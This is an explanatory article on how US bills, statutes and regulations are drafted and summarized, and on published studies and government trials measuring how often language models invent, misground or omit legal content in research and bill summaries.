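# How reliable are language models at drafting and summarizing laws and regulations?

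## How are laws drafted and summarized, and what counts as an error?

Legislative drafting is turning a policy into the text of a bill, statute or regulation. A legislative summary then explains what the text does for people who will not read it. Lawyers and analysts have long done both jobs by hand. Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do some of this work for legislators, their staff, agencies, lobbyists and journalists. The US Congress and federal agencies are a convenient example because they publish guides to their practice; state legislatures and other countries follow their own rules.

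### From idea to statute

Anyone, including agencies, interest groups and private citizens, can propose a federal bill and may help write it, but only a member of Congress may introduce it, according to *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution*, a guide from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research office. Before a bill is introduced, it usually goes through legislative counsel, the nonpartisan lawyers who turn legislators' policy ideas into bill text. No House rule requires members to use them, but nearly all do. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) lists the questions these lawyers ask: whom the policy applies to, who carries it out, what happens to someone who disobeys, when it starts, and which existing laws have to change to accommodate it. A member can usually state a policy in one sentence without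 answering any of these questions, and a drafter who doesn't ask them will answer them unintentionally.

Burke, in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the office's lawyers had prepared 30,494 bills during the 2023–2024 Congress, nearly three times the number that members introduced, along with 21,484 amendments. To save time, the office opened a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and want no legal review. Text from any source, including a language model, can therefore look like the office's work even if none of its lawyers has checked it.

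Once a House bill has a number and a committee, its sponsor can change it only by amendment. CRS analysts then write the official summary, which appears on Congress.gov, the public website for federal legislation. CRS has done this since 1935, according to the Library of Congress' *Spring 2023 Program* (2023). Barbara Perkins, who leads the section that writes the summaries, called them the "TL;DR version" of legislation, in plain English and for a broad audience, in the Library of Congress' *A Congress.gov Interview with Barbara Perkins, Head, Legislative Analysis and Services Section* (2024). The first summary is short. The Congress.gov *legislative glossary* mentions a length limit, which an older Library of Congress page put at about 250 words. Analysts write a fuller summary after a committee or chamber acts on the bill, and another if it becomes law. Even a good human summary therefore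 leaves things out on purpose, which matters when comparing it with a model's, including in CRS's own trial. The summary also has no legal force. Killion (2022), in *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a CRS guide to reading bills, warns that a clarification in a summary may not persuade a court or an agency about a disputed provision.

Most bills go no further than committee. From 1973 to 2018, the House passed about 14 percent of the measures its members introduced. If a committee takes up a bill, its members vote on amendments at a meeting called a markup and then vote on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. Perkins notes that people get confused by the wording here, because a committee that has *ordered* a bill to be reported has not yet reported it. More amendments may follow on the floor. The House and Senate must then agree on identical text, either by sending amendments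 back and forth or through a joint conference committee (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, 2025). The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the result, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

As a result, one bill number can refer to several different texts. The Government Publishing Office (GPO) releases the published versions, which can differ a great deal. Burke gives the example of the 2025 defense authorization bill, which left committee at 1,008 pages and left the House at 1,484, after members had agreed to 338 amendments. The newest version may also be hard to find. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cautions that Congress.gov can take several days to post a text after a bill is introduced or acted on. Someone who summarizes a bill on the day of a vote may therefore be reading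 text that a committee has already replaced.

### From statute to regulation

Congress often leaves the details of a program to an agency, and a regulation that the agency properly makes under that authority binds people just as a statute does. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 established the default procedure for making regulations. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out the steps. The agency first drafts a proposed rule. If the rule is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews it before the public sees it. The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and typically takes comments for at least 30 days. It reads the comments and revises the draft if it sees reason to. A significant rule then goes back to the White House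 for a second review. The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and the Office of the Federal Register notes that it must also respond to the comments there. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication.

Agencies can sometimes skip public comment. Guidance documents, in which an agency explains how it reads the law, need no comment period, and an agency may go straight to a final rule when comment would be impracticable or unnecessary. Courts can strike down a rule that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's authority or skipped a required step. Because judges look for a satisfactory explanation of the rule, a false statement in the agency's reasons can have legal consequences.

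### Where one word changes the outcome

Courts presume that Congress meant what it wrote. They will fix an obvious slip, but they will not rewrite a clause because it is loose or leaves a loophole. Killion collects cases that were decided by the meaning of very small words. Some immigrants need ten years of residence before they can ask to stay, and by statute they stop accruing time when they receive "a notice to appear". The government had sent one immigrant the required information in several mailings. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that "a" notice meant one document, so the mailings had not stopped the count. The same year it threw out the conviction of a police sergeant who had looked up a license plate for money. The computer crime statute covered information that a user was "not entitled so to obtain", and the Court read "so" to mean by using a computer that the user may access. The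 sergeant was allowed into the database, so his bad motive did not matter. Anyone rewriting either clause in ordinary English would probably have dropped the word that decided the case.

The wording of a definition also affects what a law covers. If a bill says a term "means" A, B and C, the term covers only those three, but if it says the term "includes" them, the term may also cover D. The drafting office advises against writing "includes, but is not limited to", because a court may then read a plain "includes" elsewhere in the statute as a complete list. If a bill leaves a term undefined, the definition may be in the statute that the bill amends, or in the default definitions at the front of the United States Code, the subject-by-subject compilation of federal law. Those defaults count corporations as persons, which in 2014 helped bring closely held companies under a statute protecting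 the religious exercise of "a person".

Ordinary words can also leave a law's scope unclear. The drafting office asks whether a policy for "the States" covers the District of Columbia, and whether "Federal funds" includes loan guarantees. Exceptions then narrow the scope. They sometimes appear in a distant part of the bill, and some have exceptions of their own.

"Shall" normally imposes a duty and "may" gives permission. But "may not" forbids an action, and an official who "shall have the authority to" make rules has no duty to make any.

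Many bills contain little readable policy because they consist of amending instructions, which specify the words to strike, insert or replace in an existing law, such as "strike '30 days' in section 5(b) and insert '60 days'". New text for the existing law goes inside quotation marks, where "this Act" means the law being amended; outside them, it means the new bill. Section numbers can also mislead. Congress has enacted some titles of the U.S. Code as law, and a bill amends those directly. For the other titles, a bill must amend the original statute, which is numbered differently. For example, section 102 of the Family and Medical Leave Act appears in the Code as section 2612 of title 29. Professional drafters also get cross-references wrong. Killion cites a law requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to review requirements "described in subsection (a)(2)", in a statute with no such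 subsection.

Drafts and summaries can also get dates, penalties and money wrong. A federal bill takes effect on enactment unless it sets another date. A duty without a penalty may not compel anyone. In 2017 Congress kept the requirement to hold health insurance but cut the penalty to $0, and the Supreme Court later held that two people who objected to the requirement could not sue over it because it carried no penalty. A bill that "authorizes" $50 million for a program only permits Congress to appropriate that money later, which it may never do.

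### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next piece from the text so far, and the software picks one, adds it, and repeats. The probabilities come from training, during which developers adjust billions of numerical settings until the model predicts a huge body of text well. If a user asks about a state's eviction law without supplying the text, the model answers from patterns learned in training rather than looking up the statute. People call this answering from memory, although the model has no stored copy of the law to consult. It may reproduce a famous statute word for word, but for an obscure one it may write a plausible blend of similar laws. Its answer will not include changes made to the law after training.

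Pasting the bill into the request changes the task, because the bill's actual words then influence each prediction. The model can still skip or misread a clause, and an amending bill makes little sense without the statute it changes. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates the step of supplying text. Software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds to answer from, so the answer depends on the search. If the search returns a general rule but misses an exception forty sections later, an answer faithful to the passages will still misstate the law. Killion's first piece of advice to human readers is to scan the whole bill before studying any one section, and a system that retrieves a few passages does nearly the opposite.

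### The kinds of error

A hypothetical state bill requires any landlord with ten or more rental units to return a tenant's deposit within 30 days, or within 60 if the landlord has documented damage.

| Kind of error | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Invented source | A memo cites *Harlow v. Bexley Properties*, a ruling that upheld the deadline, but no such case exists. |
| Misgrounding | A summary cites section 4 of the bill for a $500 fine, but section 4 deals only with record-keeping. |
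| Omission | A summary gives the 30-day deadline and leaves out the 60 days for documented damage. |
| Overgeneralization | A news story reports that all landlords must meet the deadline, including those with two units. |
| Outdated version | A briefing gives the deadline as 45 days, the figure in the bill before a committee shortened it. |
| Wrong legal instrument | A newsletter tells landlords that the law already binds them, while the text is still a bill. |
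| Broken cross-reference | A draft exempts landlords "described in subsection (f)" of a section that ends at subsection (d). |

Hallucination usually means output that presents a false claim, or one the cited source does not support, as fact. The first two rows are the clearest cases. An omission is harder to classify because every sentence in a summary can be true even when the summary leaves something out.

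A broken cross-reference is the only one of these errors that a reader can confirm from the text alone, and only if it points to another part of a draft that the reader has in full. An invented case looks like any other citation until someone searches for it, which takes a minute and no legal training. Citing the wrong instrument sometimes leaves a clue in the text, as when a writer calls something a law but identifies it only by a bill number. The heading doesn't show whether a federal bill became law, because it changes from "A Bill" to "An Act" as soon as one chamber passes the bill. If a summary names no version or date, a reader has reason to suspect, but not proof, that it is out of date. Misgrounding, omission and overgeneralization leave no such clues, because the citation is real and the prose reads well, so a reader has to open the law to find them.

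### Scoring a list of answers

Researchers who test models on lists of legal items generally count two things. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct. Recall is the share of correct items that are reported. Suppose a lobbyist wants a statutory survey, a table showing how many jurisdictions treat one legal question, and 20 states really do have a deposit deadline. A model lists 16 states, and 12 of them are right. Its precision is 12/16, or 0.75, and its recall is 12/20, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two:

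$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. A model that lists only two states, both correct, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.10. Its F1 is about 0.18, whereas a plain average would be 0.55. Invented entries lower precision and omissions lower recall, so the separate figures show which kind of error a model makes, while F1 alone does not. None of the three measures accounts for how much an item matters. In a test that scores a list of a bill's provisions, missing a prison term lowers the score as much as missing a reporting deadline.

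## How often do language models invent or misstate the law?

Published error rates for language models on legal questions range from 0.1 percent to 88 percent. Some of that range reflects improvement in the models, since the highest rates are for models from 2023. Much of the rest reflects differences in what researchers counted as an error, such as a false answer, a citation to a nonexistent case, or a comma in the wrong typeface. The evidence comes from controlled tests and court records, and most of it concerns judicial decisions. Legislative offices work mainly with statutes, so the results don't apply directly to their work.

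### Answering from memory

The 88 percent figure comes from *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 about them. The models had no database to search. The fourteen tasks ranged from easy ones, such as saying whether a case exists or which court decided it, to hard ones, such as stating what the court held. The researchers checked the answers to nine tasks against records. They had no answer key for the other five, so they asked a model each question twice and counted a hallucination whenever the two answers contradicted each other. This method misses mistakes that a model repeats, so the rates for those five tasks are minimums.

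On the questions with an answer key, GPT-4 hallucinated 58 percent of the time and Llama 2 88 percent. When asked whether one Supreme Court decision agreed with another, the models did about as well as random guessing. They scored best when asked whether a case exists, partly because they tended to answer yes about any case.

The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on trial court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, most of them improved sharply only on roughly the most prominent tenth of decisions. They also tended to accept false premises. When asked for the year in which the Court had overruled a case it had never overruled, they often gave one. Llama 2 resisted trick questions better, but often by denying that a real case or judge existed. All four models were more confident than their accuracy justified.

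These rates are out of date. The GPT-4 version tested was from November 2023 and had no search tool, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on missing legal authority, still quotes the 58 percent figure in its introduction. Models probably still do worse on obscure law than on famous law, because training data contains more text about famous law. Most sections of a state code are closer in fame to a trial court ruling than to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

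### Tools with a legal database

Legal publishers promoted retrieval-augmented generation as a solution to hallucinations. A Thomson Reuters executive said in 2024 that it cut hallucinations in the company's Westlaw tool "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims on 202 questions, which they preregistered to guard against choosing ones that made the tools look bad. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 about a particular jurisdiction or time, 22 with a false premise and 30 about simple facts. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI and, for comparison, GPT-4 without a database.

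The researchers scored correctness and grounding separately. An answer was correct if it was relevant and contained nothing false. A correct answer was grounded if its citations supported its main claims, misgrounded if they didn't, and ungrounded if it had none. They called an answer a hallucination if it was either incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it was ungrounded or a refusal. The distinction matters because a publisher can truthfully promise that its tool cites only real cases even when the answers are wrong or the cases don't support them.

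Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately, meaning its answers were both correct and grounded, and hallucinated on 17 percent. Westlaw's tool was accurate on about 42 percent and hallucinated on 33 percent. Its answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement counted against the whole answer. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over a sixth of the questions, but it left 62 percent incomplete. Nearly half of the answers it completed contained a hallucination. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. The grading was somewhat noisy. A fourth evaluator, working separately on a sample of 48 answers, agreed with the original labels 85 percent of the time.

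In one error, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri statute that made unauthorized camping on state land a misdemeanor, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The statute had passed and the case is real, but the answer didn't mention that the Missouri Supreme Court struck the statute down in *Byrd*. Legislative offices should worry about this kind of error, because a staff member who checked only that the link worked would have briefed a legislator on an invalid law.

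### Newer products and models

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, reported much better results in *VLAIR* (2025). In July 2025 it gave ChatGPT and three specialized products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) 200 research questions that law firms had helped write. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions using any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 percent, and clarity and fitness to share with a client for 10 percent.

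The AI products scored 74 to 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78 to 81 percent. ChatGPT's 80 percent matched the average of the specialized tools, but they beat it by six points on sources. An accuracy score of 80 percent doesn't mean a 20 percent hallucination rate, because graders could give partial credit and the score covers only questions that a product managed to answer. The comparison with lawyers is also imperfect, because the lawyers wrote shorter answers and lost marks for leaving things out. Vendors volunteered and could withdraw before publication, Lexis and Westlaw did not take part, and Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one participant. Still, the lawyers' score suggests that people who rely on a lawyer instead of an AI product will often get flawed answers too.

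The products scored an average of 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's score did not fall. Only one question asked for a fifty-state survey, which is not enough to support a conclusion about that task. LaborBench, a larger test, measures it properly.

Testing models on research questions may make them look more reliable than they are, because somebody has already worked out what to ask. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had models write whole legal documents. They gave 92 prompts, designed to produce documents like those that had gotten people into trouble in court, to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. They then looked up more than 8,000 case citations. The share of invented citations fell from about 25 percent with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 percent with the best GPT-4o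 release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These figures count only citations to cases that don't exist or whose name and number belong to different cases. They leave out real cases cited for something the court never decided, so the true error rates are higher.

A rate per citation also sounds smaller than it is. If a model invents each citation with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that a document with *n* citations contains at least one invention is

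$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

In a document with ten citations, the chance of at least one error is about 12 percent at the best GPT-4o rate and 49 percent at the GPT-5.1 rate. Real errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures. But newer models cite more cases per document, and they cite less famous cases, which take longer to check.

The harshest result comes from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over government contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. The models worked with a search system that held past rulings, summaries and commentary on the procurement law. On the multiple-choice paper, GPT-4.1 scored 74 percent and Bielik 70 percent, while Claude ran out of time after completing 30 questions,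 20 of them correctly. On the written paper, the models had to write a judgment from the facts of a dispute, and the official examiners gave all three 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. The totals were 37 out of 100 for GPT-4.1, 30 for Claude and 8 for Bielik, with a pass mark of 50.

By the examiners' account, the models often repeated provisions already printed in the exam paper, misapplied real ones, and sometimes cited articles that don't exist, so the zero doesn't mean that they invented every provision they cited. The judgments looked correct at first glance, even to the examiners, and GPT-4o, grading the same papers, gave each of them 28 out of 30 for legal provisions. This was a single case, so the zero is weak evidence about how often models fail. It is more informative when contrasted with other parts of the study, such as a separate test on 101 cases in which GPT-4.1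 extracted details such as dates, fees and deadlines with about 98 percent accuracy. The model could find facts in a document but couldn't reliably work out which provisions governed them, which a person drafting a bill has to do for every existing law the bill touches.

There are also results for models from 2026, though on a much narrower skill. Dahl and Martínez (2026), in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, complete and correct information about a source. The models had only to arrange it in the format of the Bluebook, the 500-page manual of American legal citation. On average they got 42.6 percent of citations exactly right, from 22.7 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 51.3 percent for Claude Opus 5. Enacted law was uneven:

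| Type of source | Citations exactly right, six models together |
|---|---|
| Federal statutes, printed code | 60.2% |
| State statutes, printed code | 46.6% |
| Federal regulations and other administrative law | 39.3% |
| Statutes from an electronic database | 6.6% |

These scores are weak evidence of whether the models know the law, because an answer failed if a single word was in the wrong typeface. When the researchers ignored typeface, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol in its slower "reasoning" mode rose from about 25 percent to 64.5 percent on law review citations. Serious errors were rare, but models did swap the parties to a case, drop an author's name, and make up a volume and page number for an unpublished decision, even though they had been given the right information. The researchers also gave OpenAI models from 2025 the citation exams that five law reviews use to choose their student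 editors. At four of the five, the model scored below every student who got in. Among all applicants, it ranked 131st of 291 at one school and last of 119 at another.

### From court cases to statutes

These findings only partly carry over to statutes. A court decision has a name, a date and a fixed text, so an invented one is easy to expose. The section number that a model cites from a statute will often exist even if the model misstates what the section says. Models can also invent provisions, as GPT-4 did in the test by Magesh and colleagues, but their errors about statutes are probably more often misgrounding and omission.

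Other failures occur only with case law. Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had found a sentencing statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. A model can't mistake a losing side's argument for the rule when it reads a statute, because a statute has no losing side. It also relies less on memory when working with a new bill, because the user has to supply the text.

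Statutes pose their own difficulty because legislatures keep amending them. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) measured the effect of this in *NitiBench+*, using Thai law. In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them in 2015, so a model that relies on the current text awards the sister the money and gets the case wrong, even though it cites the right section.

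The researchers gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, the correct section of the law in either the version the court had applied or the current one. They graded the answers from 0 to 10 by the standards of Thai bar examiners. Models scored 0.25 points lower on average when they read the current version of an amended section, and 0.79 points lower when the legislature had since repealed the section. Amendments that only changed the wording did not lower the score, while those that changed the rule lowered it by 0.45. The F1 score for citing the right sections did not reveal the problem, because a section keeps its number when its content changes. None of the 53 legal benchmarks that the researchers examined grades models on which version of the law they used.

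A legislative office usually needs the current text of a law, but a model's training may favor an older version. Changes in the law aren't rare. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 decisions from four Thai courts and found that half cite law that has since changed.

They also tested 33 models on 500 questions about Thai law, with and without a tool for searching the correct version of the statutes. Even with search, the best model scored 7.78 out of 10, and the best open-weight model scored 6.39. Without search, only five open-weight models could recall any Thai law. Search improved the scores of 27 models and lowered those of six. Recalling Thai statutes is hard for models that learned mostly from English text, so the scores may understate how well the same models would do on American law.

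Checking whether a cited provision exists requires a list of real ones, so a published hallucination rate for statutes may reflect the researchers' database as much as the model. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports a test of the same model-written text against two versions of one country's legal registry, built ten weeks apart. With the earlier version, 15 to 21 percent of citations appeared to be invented. With the later one, only 0.1 to 1.1 percent did, and the ranking of the four AI systems changed. Most of the apparent inventions were evidently real provisions missing from the earlier list.

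### Finding the right subsection

*BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether a model can find a provision, which it must do before it can explain it. The model received one or more sections of the United States Code and a citation, such as section 152(d)(2)(C), and had to give the exact text at that spot. Any paralegal should get this right almost every time. The models' accuracy fell as the supplied text grew longer. The lengths below are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

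| Model | Up to 4,000 tokens | Up to 16,000 | Up to 32,000 | Up to 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 64% | 38% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 65% | 48% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 72% | 57% | not tested |

The reverse task, giving the citation for a line of text, was much easier. GPT-4o was right 99 percent of the time at the shortest length and 79 percent at the longest. Matching words is apparently easier for a model than following nested letters and numbers to the correct level.

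In a variant of the task, Blair-Stanek and colleagues imitated a recent amendment by making a small change to the provision before supplying it, such as raising a number by one or turning "shall" into "may". In 1,000 trials, GPT-4 Turbo returned the unamended text 44 times and GPT-4o 10 times. The error was infrequent but serious, because the user would get outdated law even after supplying the current text.

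All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the weakness seems to have been fixable. GPT-3.5's accuracy at finding a cited provision in short texts rose from 52 to 100 percent after further training on about 10,000 examples. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to models in use at the end of 2026. The pattern of errors is more useful for deciding what to check, especially in a long bill with many levels of numbering.

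A model can also give different answers to the same question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 questions written from real lawsuits. Each question gave the facts and both sides' arguments, then asked which party should win. Even when set to be as predictable as the software allowed, each model sometimes changed which party it favored when asked the identical question again. These were hard cases with arguments on both sides, so the result doesn't show that a model will give inconsistent answers about a filing deadline. But a user who asks once sees one confident answer and can't tell whether asking again would have reversed it. Repeating the question is an easy way to expose some weak answers, although a model can also be consistently wrong.

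### Counting court filings

The most visible evidence from everyday use is the growing number of court filings with invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a database of them. Liu and colleagues combined his data with their own research and identified more than 1,000 filings by June 2026. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* reported that one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from that year. A year earlier, Vals AI had cited a figure of just over 370, but only for legal practitioners.

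These totals can't be converted into an error rate because no court records how many filings people prepared with a language model. The totals rise if models get worse, but also if more people use them, opposing lawyers start checking every citation, or judges mention the problem in more of their rulings. They leave out fabrications that nobody noticed. They also reflect users' habits as much as the quality of models, since an invented case isn't counted if a lawyer catches it before filing.

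Courts are also unusually well placed to catch these mistakes. The opposing party normally has a motive to check a filing, and the judge can fine the person who signed it. A bill summary or committee memo often has no such opponent or judge, and its errors are more likely to involve a misread section than a made-up case. A legislature may have no recorded incidents because nobody is checking.

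## How accurate are AI summaries of bills?

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which writes the official bill summaries for Congress, has tested whether language models could do the job. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that fewer than 3 percent of the models' summaries met CRS standards. But the models were probably about two years old by then, and CRS has given few details of how it ran the test. Smaller trials in Australia and France, also with old models, had mixed results. Research on how summaries go wrong is more useful than any of these scores, because it identifies the parts of a bill that a model is likely to leave out.

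### The CRS trial

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) cannot summarize bills as fast as Congress introduces them. By May 2026, members had introduced more than 14,000 bills since the start of 2025, and CRS had 12 people to summarize them, according to FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*. In its budget request, the Library of Congress (2026), which includes CRS, reported 5,407 bill summaries in fiscal year 2025, or about 450 per person. Some bills get more than one summary, while thousands of others have none or get one late.

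An October report in the Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023) noted that LC Labs, the Library of Congress's experiments group, was trying to use AI to generate summaries from bill data. In March 2024, Robert Newlen, then interim director of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), told a House subcommittee that CRS was working on five models to summarize bills and hoped to use them soon, though he was already wary of AI summaries. Politico had announced AI-written bill summaries for its paying subscribers that January, and the examples CRS reviewed "did not pass the test", as FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries* reported.

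Two years later, as Acting Librarian of Congress, Newlen told a Senate subcommittee that CRS and LC Labs had evaluated six models and judged less than 3 percent of 3,000 summaries acceptable (*Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, 2026). Donfried repeated the figure to the Committee on House Administration on June 25 and said the test had covered about 1,000 bills, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026).

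The two counts are compatible, since 3,000 summaries of 1,000 bills is three per bill. With six models, each apparently summarized about half the bills on average. Fewer than 90 of the 3,000 summaries passed.

FedScoop reported that the testing took two years. But Donfried's written testimony placed it in fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), according to *Mix and Match*, an issue of First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress. That date fits what the committee and Newlen were saying at the time. The newsletter also reports that CRS used the free versions of popular products. If ChatGPT was one of them, CRS may well have tested GPT-3.5, which ran the free version for most of that year. Early releases of GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of invented case citations in the test by Liu and colleagues. The 3 percent figure is weak evidence about the models that a congressional office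 can use at the end of 2026, which are several generations newer.

At another budget hearing in 2026, Newlen said more mildly that the tests had found "some models successful, some not", according to Legis1's *Library of Congress Budget Hearing Spotlights Cybersecurity Gaps, AI Ambitions* (2026). Even if one model wrote all the acceptable summaries, its pass rate would have been under 18 percent, assuming each of the six models wrote 500.

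### What the 3 percent figure leaves out

A summary had to meet CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Newlen and Donfried reported only the combined result, and a combined result can be very low even when the separate ones are not. If models met each of the four standards 40 percent of the time, and the failures were independent, the share of summaries that met all four would be

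$$0.4^4 \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 percent. The figure would also be under 3 percent if every summary was accurate but nearly all of them included too much irrelevant detail. The share of summaries with a factual error could therefore be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

The trial doesn't show how often the models were inaccurate, though some people have read the result that way. Legis1 opened its report on the hearing by saying that less than 3 percent of the summaries met CRS's "accuracy standards", which leaves out the other three standards. Representative Julie Johnson took the result as a warning against "a false sense of security of the accuracy of AI", and she may be right about AI.

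The results also depend on the instructions that CRS gave the models. Official summaries follow a house style, with a limited length and a neutral tone, and a model asked only to summarize a bill isn't given that style. If CRS used only that request, many of the failures may have been matters of style that a page of instructions would have fixed. But Donfried told the committee that a summary also has to explain how the bill would change the law. Many bills don't contain the law they change, so a model that receives only the bill can't do this reliably, even with good instructions.

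The study also reported no score for people. An editor might send back most of a new analyst's first drafts, so the same reviewers would need to grade some of those drafts to show how much worse the models were. It would help to know whether the reviewers could tell that a machine had written what they were grading.

A summary that CRS can't publish may still be useful as a first draft. To find out, CRS would have to compare how long its analysts take to correct AI drafts with how long they take to write summaries from scratch. A summary below CRS's standard can also be good enough for a staff member deciding whether to read a bill, if the alternative is no summary. CRS needs a higher standard because readers treat what it publishes as authoritative. The trial supports only the narrow conclusion that in 2024, CRS could not have cleared its backlog by publishing these products' summaries unedited.

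### What CRS plans for 2027

CRS has stopped trying to generate whole summaries with a model for now and wants to use AI for separate steps, such as identifying which bills are about to reach the floor. It asked Congress for $1.622 million for fiscal year 2027, which would pay for five data scientists, software and computing as part of a $5.4 million AI platform for the whole Library. Representative Stephanie Bice asked Donfried whether CRS might build its own model for bill summaries. According to excerpts published by the Committee on House Administration, Donfried answered that with funding for the platform, CRS could train a model on legislative data, which "sets us up for then producing bill summaries".

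CRS also plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot for 12 months. Neither FedScoop nor Legis1 reported whether this test will include bill summaries. If it does, CRS could answer most of the open questions by publishing a separate score for each standard and grading some of its analysts' drafts the same way.

Newlen warned the Senate that if CRS can't start its plan in fiscal 2027, the plan will very likely become obsolete because models are improving so quickly. Test results from 2024 are probably out of date for the same reason. Congressional offices are already using AI without waiting for CRS. The day before Donfried testified, Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that "most staff" use it, after the phrase "Claude responded" appeared in one of her amendment summaries.

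### Trials in Australia and France

In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial markets, compared summaries by Llama 2 with summaries by its own staff. Both summarized the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consulting firms. The assessors were not told that a machine had written some of the summaries. They gave the human summaries 81 percent of the available points and the model's 47 percent. The model had trouble finding the passages that mentioned the regulator and often missed the point of an argument. The assessors thought that using its summaries might create extra work, because someone would have to check them against the originals.

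This result comes from one old model and five documents, which were arguments about policy rather than law. Still, it fills a gap in the CRS trial. Even the human summaries lost almost a fifth of the points.

The French finance ministry had more success with LLaMandement, a model it described in a January 2024 report. A French budget bill can attract thousands of amendments, and officials have to summarize them neutrally so that ministers can respond in debate. The ministry further trained a Llama model on summaries its officials had written. In the ministry's own evaluation, the model's summaries came close to those of human drafters.

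A ministry has some reason to be generous to its own tool, and an amendment is usually much shorter than a bill. But the contrast with CRS is suggestive, because the French model had been given many examples of the type of document it had to write, while CRS used free products built for the general public. This is a reason to take Donfried's idea of training a model on legislative data seriously. It also makes it more plausible that some of CRS's rejections were about style, which a model can learn from examples.

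### How a summary goes wrong when the model has the text

Even a model that has the text of a bill can misstate the bill by leaving out the words that limit it. The best measurements of this habit come from science. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the articles and abstracts that the models were summarizing. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the original and counted three kinds:

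- a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", where the original described a particular group or number of people
- a finding in the present tense where the original used the past tense
- a recommendation where the original only described a result

For each model, they then counted how many more summaries than originals had a broad conclusion. They also tried three versions of the request. One simply asked for a summary, another told the model to work step by step, and the third told it to avoid inaccuracies. The table shows the results for four of the models on 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had broad conclusions.

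| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +56 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +55 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +48 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +19 | +4 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for three of the four models, so a legislative office can't assume that adding "be accurate" to its standard request will help. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable words, worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower than at the more typical setting of 0.7, though most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change the temperature.

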